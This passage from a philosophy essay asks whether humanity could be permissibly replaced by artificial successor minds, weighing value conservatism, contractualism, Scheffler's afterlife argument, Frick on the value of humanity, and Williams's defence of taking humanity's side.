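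Similarly, if superior minds already inhabited the Earth, hardly anyone would call it an improvement to replace them with humans.

A value conservative can agree, since she never claimed that humans are the best possible creatures. If the superior minds existed instead of ours, she would want to keep them. Pugh and colleagues count this as an advantage of Cohen's view over other defences of human nature, which have to explain why the results of blind evolution should have special value. Bostrom and Ord's question is therefore hard for someone who thinks human intelligence is at its ideal level, but fairly easy for a conservative.

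The experiment is more troubling for her. If students hold on to mugs for no good reason, the wish to hold on to *David* may be no more reliable. In a 2015 article, Nebel argued that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, and that a conservative principle about value might justify it. But much of the evidence for such a principle comes from people's reactions to cases like *David*, so the principle can't do much to show that those reactions are sound. The argument about persons is stronger, because Nebel's explanation of why an existing person matters doesn't rely on anyone's reluctance to give things up.

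### Extinction without killing

In Shiller's proposal, however, no existing person needs protection. Everyone lives out their life, and the next generation is artificial. The reasons for preserving a person don't apply to a child who is never conceived. A conservative must therefore point to something else that exists now and would perish, and the obvious candidates are humanity and human practices.

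According to some moral theories, nothing is lost here. *Extinction* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of an article in which Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, who asks whether individuals could reasonably object to an act on their own behalf. If humanity died out painlessly and by general agreement, a contractualist might have no objection. But a contractualist also has no reason to accept Shiller's proposal, because an artificial creature that nobody creates can't object to its absence.

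In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, as in P.D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but he thinks people would still lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist would see little point in starting research that might lead to a cure in fifty years. Scheffler infers that people rely on humanity having a future, more than they usually notice, to find their own activities worthwhile.

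This explains well why the last generation in the novel despairs. But in Shiller's future, unlike in the novel, we would have successors. If artificial minds read the mathematician's proof and built on it, her work would have the kind of future Scheffler thinks it needs. His example gives people a reason to want successors who care about the same things they do, and it isn't obvious that those successors have to be human.

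Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of particular people, those in the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a conflict between those reasons and their own attachments and projects.

Johann Frick thinks humanity has final value that doesn't depend on anyone's projects, and that the right response is to sustain humanity. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen cites Frick and Cohen for the view that humanity itself is an appropriate thing to conserve. If they are right, childlessness can destroy something valuable without harming anybody.

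Pugh and colleagues object to a similar argument on the grounds that only particular humans exist, not some abstract humanity. *‘Humanity’* likewise says that some writers make humanity sound almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. The idea is less mysterious than this suggests. A language can die out because parents stop teaching it, even if every speaker lives happily to old age and the children speak a richer language instead. Many people would still think that something had been lost, though not any particular speaker.

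It matters a great deal what humanity consists of, though. Frick imagines humans who live in separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that there was ever another. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". In the reverse case, the species ends, but only after artificial minds have grown up among us, learned our languages and joined our arguments, which they carry on. By Frick's reasoning, a lot of what we mean by humanity would be left. Mathematics would transfer to such minds fairly easily, but cooking, childbirth and growing old might not.

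Pugh and colleagues suggest that a changed thing is still the thing people valued if the change is organic, meaning that it keeps enough continuity with the thing's form, function and history. All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing its character, but a glass tower in the main quad would damage that character, even if it were built slowly. They admit that the notion is vague, and Cohen would probably have applied it strictly. He thought it ghastly for a man to replace his defective flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts. Replacing all future children with artificial ones looks at least as drastic, even if it took a thousand years.

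Conserving humanity also requires far fewer people than might otherwise live. A language survives with ten thousand speakers, and humanity could survive in a few towns. Shiller's token population would therefore satisfy such a conservative, provided those people could preserve enough of what she values. She has a good reason to oppose extinction, but a much weaker one to oppose giving nearly everything else to the new minds.

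### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams defended humanity without claiming that it has a special value. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or unimportant. People care about other humans because they are human, and he thinks this can be a reason by itself, without appeal to any impressive capacities humans have.

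Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They understand us well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until someone removes us. Some humans might feel bound to help the aliens if the aliens were right. Williams thinks the only question left for these people would be whose side they are on.

Williams challenges the replacement argument at an earlier step than Cohen does. He denies that humans must decide their own fate by measuring their value on a neutral scale, so he doesn't need to add 20 points, or 900, to humanity's score.

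Peter Singer replied that people also ask this question in wars and in racial or religious conflicts, to discourage anyone from wondering whether their own side is right. Williams had anticipated the comparison with racism and thought it failed, partly because racists usually rely on supposed facts about the people they despise and not on skin colour alone. That may be true of most racists, but someone could be loyal to a race without holding any false beliefs about the others, and this loyalty would justify very little. Williams's remaining point is that humans don't have to be neutral about their own removal, just as a person doesn't have to be neutral about being killed for her organs, even if killing her would be optimal.

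Pugh and colleagues discuss his related worry that people who want to enhance humanity endanger "our *ethical* identity as a species" and express a kind of hatred for what we are. They answer that improving something isn't disloyal. A wife may help her husband overcome his envy out of love, but if she leaves him for a less envious man, she has replaced him. The comparison is a good defence of enhancement, but it also makes replacement look disloyal.

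Even so, loyalty to humanity has limits, as other loyalties do. Parents may favour their own children, but they may not rob other people's children. Humans may likewise decline to create superior minds that would replace them, but if such minds already existed, loyalty wouldn't entitle humans to destroy them. Those minds might also be as loyal to one another as humans are.

Williams's question also suits an invasion better than it suits Shiller's gradual replacement, which has no enemies. People who raised and loved artificial children might not agree that those children were on the other side.
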